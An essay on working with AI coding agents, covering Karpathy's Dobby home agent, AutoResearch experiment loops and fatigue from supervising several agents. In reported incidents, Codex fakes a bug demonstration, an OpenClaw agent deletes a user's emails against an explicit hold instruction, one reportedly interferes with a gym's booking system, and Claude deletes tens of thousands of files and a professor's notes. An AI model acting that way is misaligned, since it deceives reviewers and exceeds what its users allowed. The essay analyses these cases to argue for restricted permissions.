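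A manager agent lowers *h* by taking over the scheduling and some of the remembering. The programmer still has to do the final review, and an agent's own evidence can mislead him. Luu once received a convincing video in which Codex appeared to reproduce a bug. When he tried to reproduce it by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. A running copy is better evidence than a video because the reviewer can test it himself. Steinberger was also speaking for a company that sells agents, although he admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to have an agent design the whole process. His main constraint was now his own attention, which he couldn't easily increase.

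### Token throughput as a goal

Karpathy told Guo that he feels nervous when he has subscription left over, because it means he hasn't maximised his "token throughput", the amount of model output he keeps in use. If he runs out of tokens with one company, he tries to switch to another. He compared the feeling to his time as a PhD student, when idle GPUs made him nervous because he was wasting computing power.

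The comparison is reasonable when it comes to waste, since an unused subscription is also paid-for capacity. But a student's training run usually ends with a number that shows whether the experiment worked, while an agent's finished feature needs a review. A person who can supervise six agents will use more tokens by running ten, but won't get any more work properly checked.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how much useful work an agent did. The bloated programs that Karpathy complained about in January took more tokens to write than the short versions that replaced them. Token use also varies between tools, and Steinberger found that Codex filled its context window far more slowly than Claude Code. At the July conference, Embiricos said that getting value out of agents was "not token maxing" and proposed "value maxing" instead, but he didn't explain how to measure value. OpenAI charges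 many customers by the token, which makes the remark more credible, though he was also promoting cheaper models.

Lines of code have the same weakness. The Hacker News user woeirua called Steinberger's 300,000 lines slop and said a person could probably have done the same work in 20,000. That figure is a guess, but it's fair to suspect bloat, especially with several agents, because one can easily write a function that another has already written. To counter this, Steinberger spends about 20% of his time having agents clean up the code. They look for duplicated and unused code, split up large files and add tests. His subscriptions cost about $1,000 a month, and he estimated that paying by the token would have cost five to ten times as much.

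Karpathy's goal of using his full allowance makes more sense for someone still learning what agents can do, because an unused allowance is also a missed chance to try something. His token use is a poor measure of how much programming he gets done. On 2 April, Karpathy (2026) wrote that a large fraction of his recent token throughput was going into personal knowledge bases, which are collections of notes that a model writes and maintains, and less into code.

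### Fatigue and switching between tasks

Karpathy's instinct when waiting for an agent was to start more tasks, and he called this "very stressful". Willison (2026) said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that he can run four agents on four different problems, but by about 11 a.m. he is "wiped out for the day". He said that using them well takes all of his 25 years of experience.

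The calculation above makes this less surprising. With 20-minute jobs that each need about seven minutes of attention, four agents fill a person's time, and most of the work is making decisions. A programmer who writes code by hand also makes hard decisions, but typing out a routine function between them is probably less tiring than moving straight to another agent's problem.

But Willison also finds interruptions much less disruptive than before. Programmers used to need two to four hours of quiet to build up a mental picture of the code and work with it. Now he needs two minutes every so often to tell an agent what to do next, and he can do something else in between. His two observations are compatible. The agent's conversation and files preserve much of the detail he would otherwise have to remember, so it's easier to stop, but he still has to think about four problems in one morning.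 Two minutes is also too short for a careful review of the agent's work.

Willison has talked to many people who stay up an extra half hour to give their agents more work and then wake at four in the morning. He sees an element of gambling and addiction in this. His evidence comes from conversations, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. People who tried running several agents, disliked it and went back to one are also less likely to give talks about it.

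A later account, *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026), describes agents building a video game around the clock on several computers. They complete about eight sets of changes a day, and Corwin spends an hour each night playing the game. That hour allows about seven and a half minutes to review each set, though Corwin also spends a lot of time talking to an AI assistant. Playing is a good way to find out whether a game is fun, though it may not reveal code that will be hard to change later.

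Steinberger limits the work in two ways. He saves code cleanup for days when he is tired, because it needs less concentration. When he is out or seeing friends, he only sends an agent a one-line idea from his phone and looks at the result later on his Mac. He could also review and merge the code on his phone, but he doesn't, because the work is "already addictive enough as-is".

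## A home automation system built by conversation

In January 2026 Karpathy spent about a week on an agent that runs his house. He named it Dobby, after the house elf in Harry Potter, and he texts it orders on WhatsApp. Dobby controls his speakers, lights, heating, shades, pool, spa and security system. He told Guo that he used to need about six apps for all this, which he no longer needs.

The work began slightly earlier than his account suggests. Blockchain.News' *How Claude Code Empowers Lutron Home Automation* (2025) summarises Karpathy's 28 December post about connecting Claude Code to his Lutron home automation system. Claude Code found the Lutron controllers on his home network, identified their firmware, looked up the documentation online and guided him through pairing, which authorises a new program to control the system. Dobby probably developed from ordinary coding sessions like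 this one.

### Finding the speakers

Karpathy told the agent he thought he had Sonos speakers at home and asked it to try to find them. Every device on a home network has a numerical address, so the agent scanned the addresses and found the Sonos system, which had no password.

The agent then searched the web for the speakers' API (application programming interface), the commands other programs use to control them. It found the commands and asked Karpathy whether he wanted to try them. He asked it to play something in the study, and music came out. Guo said this had taken about three prompts.

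He needed much less technical knowledge here than for the camera dashboard in February, when he had to name the software he wanted. He didn't have to know what a network scan was, or even be sure he owned the speakers.

He could also check the result without reading any code. If the agent had found the wrong device, misunderstood the commands or confused two rooms, he would have heard nothing, or music from somewhere else. He would have lost a few seconds on a failed attempt. Similarly, he could see whether the lights went on and off.

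But hearing music confirms only that the speakers play. In *Claude & Sonos*, Matt Mullenweg (2026) described a rougher evening with Claude Code and the 29 Sonos speakers in his Houston house. Claude found that they were all on WiFi, with Sonos's own wireless network switched off, and blamed this for about 89 million lost packets of data. While changing the setup, it temporarily disabled several devices and had Mullenweg walk around the house plugging in cables. Everything worked in the end, but Claude then tried to play a celebratory song on the outdoor speakers around midnight.

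A comment under the post, apparently by Mullenweg, says that somebody had probably switched the Sonos network off on purpose because they thought it was less reliable. Claude could not have learned that reason from the speakers. Karpathy had only asked for a song, which he could stop, whereas Mullenweg let the agent change settings that other people had chosen. Mullenweg could hear that the speakers worked that night, but he would need weeks of use to know whether the new setup was better.

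### The camera alerts

Dobby also watches the street through a camera pointed outside Karpathy's house. When a program detects a change in the picture, it passes the video to a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, that can interpret images. Dobby then sends Karpathy a WhatsApp message with a picture and a sentence saying, for instance, that a FedEx truck has just pulled up.

The first step saves a lot of computing. A camera that records ten images a second produces 864,000 a day, and most show the same empty street. A simple program can compare each image with the previous one and discard those that hardly differ, so the much slower vision model processes only the rest.

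These alerts are harder to check than the speakers. Karpathy can spot a false alarm because the message includes the picture, but if Dobby misses a truck, he gets no message and may never find out. To measure how often that happens, he would have to compare a day's recording with that day's messages. He didn't tell Guo whether he had. A missed parcel hardly matters, but he would need to know how often the system misses things before relying on it to report a burglar.

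Guo pointed out that Karpathy still had to make some design decisions, such as which frames to take from the video. Somebody also has to decide how large a change must be before the model looks at it. If the threshold is too low, swaying branches will trigger a check, and if it is too high, the system may miss a person walking past in the dark. Somebody must also choose which events deserve a message. An agent can suggest answers, but Karpathy has to decide how many interruptions he will put up with.

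The same goes for his commands. When he texts "sleepy time", all the lights go off. A family with small children might want the hall light left on and would have to tell the agent.

### What a claw adds

Karpathy calls Dobby a "claw", after Steinberger's program OpenClaw. He told Guo that a claw keeps looping in its own sandbox (a closed-off environment) and does things for its owner "even if you're not looking". *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) defines claws as agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and can schedule tasks as well as follow direct instructions.

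An ordinary coding session waits for the user after each request, but a claw can start working again by itself. Aktagon's *Claws* (2026) explains that OpenClaw does this through a "heartbeat", a mechanism that starts scheduled work. A delivery alert depends on something like this, because Karpathy wouldn't know to ask about a truck that had just arrived.

OpenClaw also keeps its memory in text files that remain after a session ends. A user can explain once what a phrase like "sleepy time" means, and the agent can save the definition and read it again a month later. Karpathy thought OpenClaw's memory was much more sophisticated than the shortened conversation that a coding agent keeps by default.

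The messaging channel lets people use a claw away from their desks. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user sent OpenClaw a voice note over Telegram, and it transcribed the note using a paid OpenAI service. To save money, the user asked whether it could use Parakeet, a speech recognition model, instead. OpenClaw built a small transcription program around Parakeet, tested it and set itself up to use the program for later voice notes. Karpathy thought an identity behind a WhatsApp number, which remembers what people tell it, was close to what most people already imagine an AI to be.

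It isn't clear whether Dobby ran on OpenClaw. In February, after buying a Mac Mini to experiment with claws, Karpathy wrote that he was "a bit sus'd to run OpenClaw specifically" and didn't yet know what his setup would look like. He was interested in NanoClaw because its core is about 4,000 lines long, which is little enough code for him to keep in his head and audit. It also runs everything in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. He had called OpenClaw a "400K lines of vibe coded monster", in a remark Aktagon quotes. That is about a hundred times as much code as NanoClaw's core, too much for anyone to quickly check how it handles passwords.

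### Should the apps exist?

Using Dobby convinced Karpathy that the apps that came with his devices "shouldn't even exist", in a certain sense. He thinks manufacturers should offer APIs and let agents use them directly. An agent can combine devices from several companies in ways that no single company's app allows. He gave his treadmill as another example. He wanted to record how often he exercised without having to log in to a website and click through its pages.

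Karpathy went further in a February post, quoted in gu-log's *This Morning, Karpathy Wanted to Exercise* (2026), and called the app store "an increasingly outdated concept". He told Guo that the software industry's customers would become agents acting for humans instead of the humans themselves. He admitted that his own setup still required some vibe coding, which few people would do, but he expected it to become free and trivial within one to three years.

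His own example supports a weaker claim. He had the agent build a dashboard that shows all of his lights, so he still wanted a screen, only not the manufacturer's. By June he was putting it more that way himself. Willison (2026) quotes a post about Claude Fable 5 in which Karpathy said that his demand for software was growing and that one could now ask for "bespoke single-use apps". (Claude was his employer's product by then.)

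A company that makes money from its app also has little reason to offer a good API. And if Sonos changes its commands, it will update its own app, but Karpathy will have to notice that Dobby no longer works and get it fixed. Home Assistant, an existing program that connects devices from many manufacturers, is an intermediate solution. In Android Authority's *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Dhruv Bhutani describes giving Claude access to his system and having it look for problems. With this arrangement, the agent works through a program that other people maintain, and the homeowner can still use the ordinary controls.

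### What Karpathy did not connect

Karpathy did not give Dobby access to his email or calendar. He told Guo that he was "still a little bit suspicious", that the technology was new and unpolished, and that he didn't want to give it full access to his digital life yet. He thought security and privacy were perhaps the main reasons he hadn't taken claws further, though other projects had also distracted him.

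Email is riskier than a speaker because an inbox contains years of private messages, and its owner can usually use it to reset the passwords of other accounts. Anyone can also send an email, and a model may mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. Still, Karpathy's caution is not entirely consistent, because he did connect the security system. A wrongly disarmed alarm could do more harm than a deleted calendar entry. The risk depends largely on whether Dobby can only look through the camera or can also switch the alarm off, and Karpathy didn't say.

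Others had already found good reasons for caution. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a quick search by the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had found hundreds of OpenClaw control servers exposed on the internet. An intruder could use them to read months of private messages and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. *Agents Unleashed* notes that developers had fixed some of the early flaws, and that many users ran OpenClaw on a separate computer to protect their data from attackers and the agent's accidents.

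### An inbox in February

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, ran an OpenClaw agent on a separate computer, a Mac Mini, but it still deleted emails from her main inbox after she connected it in February. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest what she might archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. She couldn't stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to the Mac Mini.

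TechBriefly reports a loss of more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Both rely on what Yue posted. She said her real inbox was so large that it filled the context window, and the agent lost her instruction when it shortened the conversation. This is a known weakness of long sessions, so her explanation is plausible. In a reply quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also told another user that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

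Whatever the cause, Yue had asked only for suggestions, and an agent can suggest deletions without having permission to delete emails. With read-only access, the mail service would have blocked any deletion, even if her instruction was no longer in the agent's context.

The agent's weeks of good behaviour were also weaker evidence of its reliability than they seemed. The test inbox was smaller, so it probably never filled the context window, and the instruction was never lost. Testing an agent on unimportant data is sensible, but the test has to be as large as the real job to reveal this kind of failure.

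Agents sometimes harm people who never chose to use one. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, August 2026) describes an agent that reportedly removed somebody from a gym's waiting list. It was harmless, even delightful, when Karpathy's agent found an undocumented way into his own speakers, but the same ability is a problem when the system belongs to somebody else.

### Access first, then the task

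Programmers limited what software could access long before agents existed. A researcher who had found several flaws in OpenClaw told 404 Media that people should likewise run agents in isolated environments and separate things where possible, so that a break-in does limited damage. A person can now describe a job in one sentence and leave the agent to work out the steps. He can't approve steps he hasn't thought of, but he can decide in advance which accounts and devices the agent can reach.

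Watching an agent and stepping in if necessary is not a good substitute for restricting its permissions. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy. But the copy contained a Windows directory junction, an entry that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to one elsewhere, and Claude misjudged where the test copy ended. An account with no permission to change the real files would have prevented the loss.

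Recovery also depends on whether the agent can reach the backups. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross explains that Baude got the files back only because Dropbox had kept older versions that Claude could not reach. Claude might also have deleted a backup stored in a folder it could edit.

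For the delivery alerts, Dobby needs pictures from one camera and a way to message one person. It does not need to unlock a door, and if it mistakes a bus for a FedEx truck, Karpathy gets a useless text. If he later wanted it to say which parcel had arrived, it would need the tracking emails. Connecting his inbox would be quickest, but he could instead forward shipping notices automatically to a separate address and let Dobby read only that one. Dobby could then do the same job without access to the rest of his mail.

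## AutoResearch: an experiment loop that runs without a person

Even with several agents running, Karpathy had to hand out each job and review the result, so his attention limited how much they could do. With AutoResearch, which he published in March 2026, he tried to remove himself completely from one kind of work. An agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries something else. It can repeat this all night.

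Karpathy told No Priors that to get the most out of the new tools, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". He wanted to arrange everything once and "hit go". Tuning a model suits this approach unusually well. A researcher who does it by hand changes a setting, waits for the training run, compares two numbers and picks the next setting. With five-minute runs, that means repeating these steps twelve times an hour, and most of the decisions come down to which number is lower.

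He also had an older interest in recursive self-improvement, the idea that language models could improve language models. He described his small GPT-2-sized models as a playground for studying it. AutoResearch is a mild version of the idea because the agent changes the training code of a different, much smaller model and, as Kahn pointed out, doesn't change itself.

### Three files and one score

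In the project's introduction, *autoresearch* (2026), Karpathy lists three files that matter. The first, prepare.py, stays the same throughout. It downloads the text, builds the tokenizer and contains the code that scores a model. The agent may change anything in train.py, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines. The person writes program.md, which contains the instructions for running the experiments.

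According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), the agent begins by running train.py unchanged to get a score to beat. It then edits the file to try one idea, commits the edit and starts a training run, which stops after 300 seconds, not counting start-up. The agent logs the commit, the score, the memory used and a short description. If the score improved, the next experiment builds on the new code. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version. If a typo crashes a run, the agent fixes it and tries again, but if the idea itself is at fault, it logs a crash and moves on. Karpathy expected about 100 experiments in a night.

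Fixing the training time, rather than the number of training steps, makes the comparison practical. If the agent makes the model larger, each step takes longer, so the model trains on less text in five minutes and has to learn more from it to score better. With a fixed number of steps, the larger model could score better just because it trained for longer.

The agent must not edit prepare.py, which contains the scoring code, because it could lower the score by changing that code. But this rule is only a sentence in program.md, and Karpathy advises users to "disable all permissions" before they start, presumably meaning the prompts that ask for approval. Making the file read-only for the agent would be safer.

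The default instructions file, program.md, has no rule for when the agent should stop the loop as a whole and report, although Kahn repeats an analyst's description of the instructions as including one. A guide to the project by the company Verdent quotes a passage from program.md headed "NEVER STOP", and the *Reference Guide* also describes a loop that continues indefinitely. Each run has a time limit, but a person has to stop the loop.

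### Bits per byte

The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training. Lower is better. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and its loss is −ln *p*. This loss comes in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, which is exactly one bit, so dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. The full definition is:

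bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

If a model's average loss is 2.8 nats per token, and the average token covers 4 bytes of text, its score is 2.8 / (0.693 × 4), or about 1.01 bits per byte. A byte normally takes 8 bits to store, so a compression program built on this model could shrink the text to about an eighth of its size.

Loss per token would be misleading if two models split text differently. Suppose a second model has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens average 5 bytes, and its loss is 3.3 nats per token. That is higher than the first model's loss per token, but each prediction covers more text. On a million bytes, the first model makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 700,000 nats, while the second makes 200,000 with a total loss of 660,000. The second model is better when measured in bits per byte, at 0.95 against 1.01.

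The agent in AutoResearch can't use this, because prepare.py fixes the vocabulary at 8,192 tokens. The unit helps when a person changes the tokenizer, as Karpathy suggests for smaller computers. But it does not make scores on different texts comparable. After Karpathy switched nanochat to a new dataset in early March, he warned in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that the new scores could not be compared with the old ones.

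### What the agent found in nanochat

Karpathy's best-known results came from a private version of AutoResearch, which he ran on a 12-layer nanochat model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) summarises his post of 9 March. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them lowered the loss. (At five minutes each, 700 runs would take 58 hours one after another, so the private version probably used shorter runs or several at once.)

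He then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and measured its "time to GPT-2", the time a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests. It fell by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Karpathy had not expected this to work. He had tuned the model by hand, with two decades of experience, and thought it was in good shape. But the agent found that he had forgotten to apply weight decay to the value embeddings. Weight decay shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. Value embeddings are extra tables of numbers, looked up by token, that feed into some of the model's layers. The agent also found better values for the betas of Adam, part of the optimizer. The betas set how much weight Adam gives to earlier gradients compared with the latest one. gu-log's summary also lists a missing multiplier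 in the attention layers, which determine which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction.

None of these ideas is new, and Karpathy could have found any of them himself. He told Guo that the settings interact, so changing one may require changing the others. A person gets tired of rechecking settings he has already tuned, but an agent can do it hundreds of times.

The gain on the larger model is unlikely to be luck. When Karpathy ran the previous record's command seven times, the test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565, so a single good run would have been weak evidence of improvement. For the new record, he did five identical runs, which averaged 0.2690.

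It is less certain that each individual change helped, because a loop that keeps every new best score will also keep some lucky ones. If an agent makes 100 changes that have no effect, and the score moves a little at random each time, the first change has a one in two chance of beating the baseline. The next has a one in three chance of being the best so far, then one in four, and so on. These chances add up to about 4.2, so the loop would keep about four useless changes on average. With 700 changes it would keep about six, while Karpathy's agent kept about 20.

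One remedy is to require a minimum margin of improvement. A model-training contest that OpenAI sponsored in the spring required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (Mintlify, 2026). Another remedy is to remove the components of the finished result one at a time and check whether each one helps. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power, did this after having Codex and Claude Code run about 10,000 experiments on a similar contest. In May, the agents beat the human record by reaching the target in 2,930 training steps instead of 2,990. One especially thorough round of removals, with some settings tuned again, saved about 20 steps because some components of the winning recipes had been doing harm.

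### Lütke's model and Shopify's Liquid

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, was among the first to try the method elsewhere. He ran AutoResearch overnight on a model trained on internal company data, and Kahn reports that it ran 37 experiments and produced a 19% performance gain. Lütke had asked for both better quality and higher speed, and it is unclear which the 19% refers to. Nobody outside Shopify can repeat the experiment.

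His work on Liquid is easier to examine because the code is public. Liquid is a template engine that Lütke created in 2005. It reads a template, such as one for a product page, and fills in details like the name and price. Lütke wrote instructions for the agent in a file called autoresearch.md, and a script it could use to run the tests. According to Willison, the agent found dozens of small optimisations. Together they made reading and filling in templates 53% faster and reduced memory allocations (the program's requests for new memory) by 61%.

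This example involves no neural network, so the method does not depend on training models. It needs a score and an easy way to measure it. Karpathy told Guo that making code faster without changing its behaviour was a "perfect fit". Tests check the behaviour and a clock measures the speed, much like the success criteria he gives agents in everyday coding. Like those criteria, these checks don't measure whether the code has become harder to read.

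### Comparisons with ordinary hyperparameter search

Some researchers thought Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, the years-old practice of using programs to search for good hyperparameters. These are the settings that a person chooses before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's numbers. Karpathy replied that an older branch of AutoML, which searches for better network designs, was "totally useless by comparison". His agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. He admitted to another critic that without more specific instructions the agent tends to do something resembling hyperparameter tuning. He had briefly considered calling the project "autotune".

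*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested the criticism on Karpathy's own task. The researchers gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time, in five-minute runs, and repeated the experiment three times. The classical methods could change only 14 settings taken from train.py. One kind of agent had the same restriction, and another could rewrite the whole file, as in AutoResearch.

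| Method | What it could change | Average best score (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | all of train.py | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | all of train.py | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

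TPE sorts past runs into good and bad ones and tries settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. It needs no language model, and it did as well as an agent with Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between them is 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between repetitions, though Ferreira and colleagues say that the agent "still falls short". The restricted agent did worse than random search, even though more than half of the random search runs crashed for lack of memory. The restricted agent stayed close to the starting settings, while random search tried settings further away.

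The best result came from Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES tracks a promising region of settings and adjusts its centre and shape after each run. On 30% of the runs, the language model receives this information and may replace the settings CMA-ES suggests. In one run, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens, and the language model changed this to 131,072, a power of two that suits the GPU. CMA-ES gets information about the hardware only through the scores. But when the 27B Qwen model decided 80% of the runs, the average worsened to 0.9902, almost where it had started. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) similarly gives the agent a statistical model of past results to consult.

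The test was somewhat harder for the agents than Karpathy's set-up, because they could not look anything up and had to return a complete new file each time instead of working with tools. The researchers also helped the classical methods by choosing a sensible range for each of the 14 settings by hand. On the other hand, the 24 hours didn't include the time the language models took to answer. Newer models would probably do better than Opus 4.6, which already did much better than Qwen. But for tuning only a dozen known settings, TPE is the cheaper choice.

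*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) is more favourable to agents. Over 27 days, agents using Claude and Gemini completed 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam video. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results, and Li takes this as evidence that the agents were doing real design work. The evidence is weak because one of the available video models suited the task far better than the image models, so architecture would have explained much of the variation whoever chose the combinations.

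Li's comparison of the agents with random search is more informative. After 50 experiments, the agents' best model had an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The agents also seemed to find good combinations sooner. But Li elsewhere gives the agents' best result as 0.9245, which is hard to reconcile with 0.985. Li attributes most of the improvement over the whole period to repairs of faulty infrastructure.

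The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible, gives a longer record of what people and agents contribute. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records up to March, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit a specialised AI agent along with a person, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate. Across all 77 records, shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 in the total speedup of 31 times. METR also notes that recent human records look much the same, and that nobody knows how closely people directed the agents.

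Agents do less well when they have to match months of human work. On a test called NanoGPT-Bench, Codex, Claude Code and AutoResearch recovered only 9.3% of human progress, mostly by tuning hyperparameters, according to a summary on Backlist. In Prime Intellect's record, however, agents beat the best human result by 2%, using thousands of runs. Neither result shows whether agents would have thought of the ideas behind the human record.

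### What a five-minute score leaves out

With enough attempts, an agent can fit a model to the text used for scoring instead of to language in general. This is probably a small problem in AutoResearch, because the scoring text is about 21 million tokens long and 20 changed settings can't hold much information about it. Karpathy's new record also held up on the 22 separate tests.

A badly chosen rule is a greater danger. In the OpenAI-sponsored contest, which also used bits per byte, anthonymaio reports in *Return to the Competition* that he scored 0.9642 with an n-gram cache, a table of short token sequences used to help predict what comes next. His entry without the table scored 1.1229. The organisers then banned such caches retroactively. The cache had improved his score, but the organisers wanted something else and realised this only when they saw the entries. An overnight loop would also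 have kept the cache and built the next hundred experiments on it.

The five-minute limit can also favour the wrong changes. The loop can keep a version of the model that learns quickly and then stops improving over one that starts slowly but would end up better. Karpathy acknowledges in his introduction that AutoResearch finds the best model for one machine in that time, so results on different GPUs aren't comparable.

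Karpathy had run into a similar problem a month earlier. nanochat processed about half a million tokens per training step, which he had found worked well for a 12-layer model. When he tested a 26-layer model, it did better with a million. A loop that ran only on the small model would have chosen the smaller number every time. The 20 changes from March did carry over to 24 layers, but he had to train the larger model to find that out.

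Frontier models are much larger still. Karpathy wrote on X that all the big laboratories would work this way, trying ideas on small models and promoting the best to larger ones, and that the rest was "just engineering". METR was more cautious in its July 2026 report, writing that agents could plausibly solve many toy problems well without being able to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms. Encouragingly, the Muon optimizer, which a person introduced in the speedrun, was later used in large models such as Kimi K2. But METR classed Muon as a breakthrough, and none of the agents' four records came close to that.

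Many tasks have no usable score. "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it," Karpathy told Guo. Even nanochat has requirements that the score doesn't measure. Karpathy may reject a faster version if the code is ugly, much longer or too obscure, and it has to work for models of several sizes. The agent's instructions in program.md include a preference for simple changes, but Karpathy makes the final decision.

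He also cautioned that the whole approach was still "bursting at the seams", and that people who went too far ahead would find it "net not useful". In AutoResearch, the kind of nonsensical change that frustrated him elsewhere usually wastes five minutes, because the score gets worse and the agent discards it, but in work without a score, someone has to notice the bad change.

### Steering through program.md

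A person who uses AutoResearch as intended edits program.md, starts the agent and reads the log the next day, without writing any Python or approving experiments. Karpathy called his own program.md a "crappy attempt" at describing how a researcher should work, with suggestions such as looking at the architecture and then at the optimizer.

In his next round, Karpathy added an instruction to take ideas from modded-nanogpt, the code behind the speedrun. With that instruction, the agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new parts for the model, some of which helped. The time to GPT-2 fell another 8%, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Karpathy didn't have to choose or write the parts himself, but he had to know that the project existed and that its ideas, which other people had spent almost two years developing, might suit nanochat.

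An error in the instructions can also affect every experiment that night. Prime Intellect found this in a later comparison of models, when it gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the score's random variation. An agent that relied on this estimate might dismiss small but real improvements. The agents measured the variation themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs tended to rank near the top. It would be safer to tell an agent to measure such a number than to supply it.

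Karpathy compared a set of these files to a research organisation. One might take more risks, and another might hold fewer morning meetings. Guo proposed a contest in which people write different versions of program.md for the same hardware, and a model then studies the results and writes a better version. Karpathy thought this was a great idea.

It would be slow, though. One experiment takes five minutes, but a fair trial of program.md takes at least a night, and luck affects the outcome. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the same agent, using Claude Opus 4.6 and the same instructions, had final scores with a standard deviation of 0.0027 across three 24-hour runs. If a new version of program.md improved the score by 0.002, a person would need many such runs to be sure the improvement wasn't luck. Most people will therefore read the log and use their judgment to edit the file, for example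 when they see that the agent has spent half the night on the learning rate.

Karpathy also imagined strangers on the internet contributing experiments from their own computers. Somebody might have to try 10,000 ideas to find one that works, but others could check that one with a few training runs. He had not found a design he liked, partly because running code from strangers is dangerous.

### Loop engineering

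By June, programmers were applying the idea to ordinary software. Osmani's *Loop Engineering*, an essay of 7 June, defines loop engineering as designing a system that prompts the agent in your place. He quotes Steinberger, who had told programmers to design "loops that prompt your agents". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, said that he no longer prompted Claude himself and that his job was "to write loops".

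Such a loop works much like Steinberger's manager agent, but it can start on a schedule, such as every morning, and it uses a file outside the conversation to track what is done and what comes next. Osmani says that OpenAI uses scheduled agents for routine work such as sorting reports and summarising failed tests. Anything a run finds goes to an inbox for a person to look at.

Claude Code has a command that keeps an agent working until a condition is true. It differs from AutoResearch in how it decides that a result is good. After every turn, a separate small model judges whether the condition is met. In Osmani's example, the condition is that all the tests in one folder pass and the style checker finds no problems, so the small model only has to read what other programs have measured. If the condition were that a settings page is easy to use, the model would have to rely on its own judgment,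 and the loop could stop at a page that customers hate.

Osmani thought loops might be the future but said he was sceptical, and he warned readers about token costs, which can vary wildly. Cherny and Steinberger have less reason to worry about these costs because they work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the tokens.

Karpathy's AutoResearch agent discarded about 97% of its experiments, but each one was cheap. At the roughly $3 per GPU-hour that he quoted for nanochat, a five-minute run on one GPU costs 25 cents, plus tokens. At the same price, the 14,000 GPU-hours behind Prime Intellect's record would cost about $42,000, for an improvement of 2%. A laboratory that trains large models might earn that back if the improvement carries over to them. A small company whose loop writes features nobody has asked for also has to pay an employee to read each feature before discarding it.

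## MenuGen: a design error in working code

Most software has no score like the one in AutoResearch, and a program can work every time its author tries it and still contain an error. One of Karpathy's favourite examples is a payment error in MenuGen, his app that illustrates restaurant menus. He described it on 20 April at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, a San Francisco event for founders and researchers. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the venture capital firm, had asked him which human skills become more valuable as agents do more.

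Karpathy posted the conversation on his blog ten days later. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he explains that a model wrote the summary and cleaned up the transcript, and that he read the result and saw no glaring mistakes. The model also cut a few of his words, which remain in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (Karpathy, 2026), a transcript closer to the spoken version. One of the cuts affects how much weight to give his praise of agents.

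A MenuGen user photographs a menu. The app sends the photo to an OpenAI model, which reads the names of the dishes, and an image generator makes a picture of each one. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment company. In the agent's first version of the payment code, MenuGen took the email address from each Stripe payment and added the credits to the Google account with the same address.

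### Two customers

Mina and Leo, two invented customers, sign in with Google and each buy $5 of credits. Stripe's payment page asks buyers for an email address unless the app has already supplied one, according to Stripe's *The Checkout Session object*. Mina types the address of her Google account, and Leo types his work address out of habit.

| | Mina | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Google account | mina@example.com | leo@example.com |
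| Address typed at checkout | mina@example.com | leo@office.example |
| If MenuGen matches by email | gets her credits | pays and gets nothing |
| If MenuGen matches by user ID | gets her credits | gets his credits |

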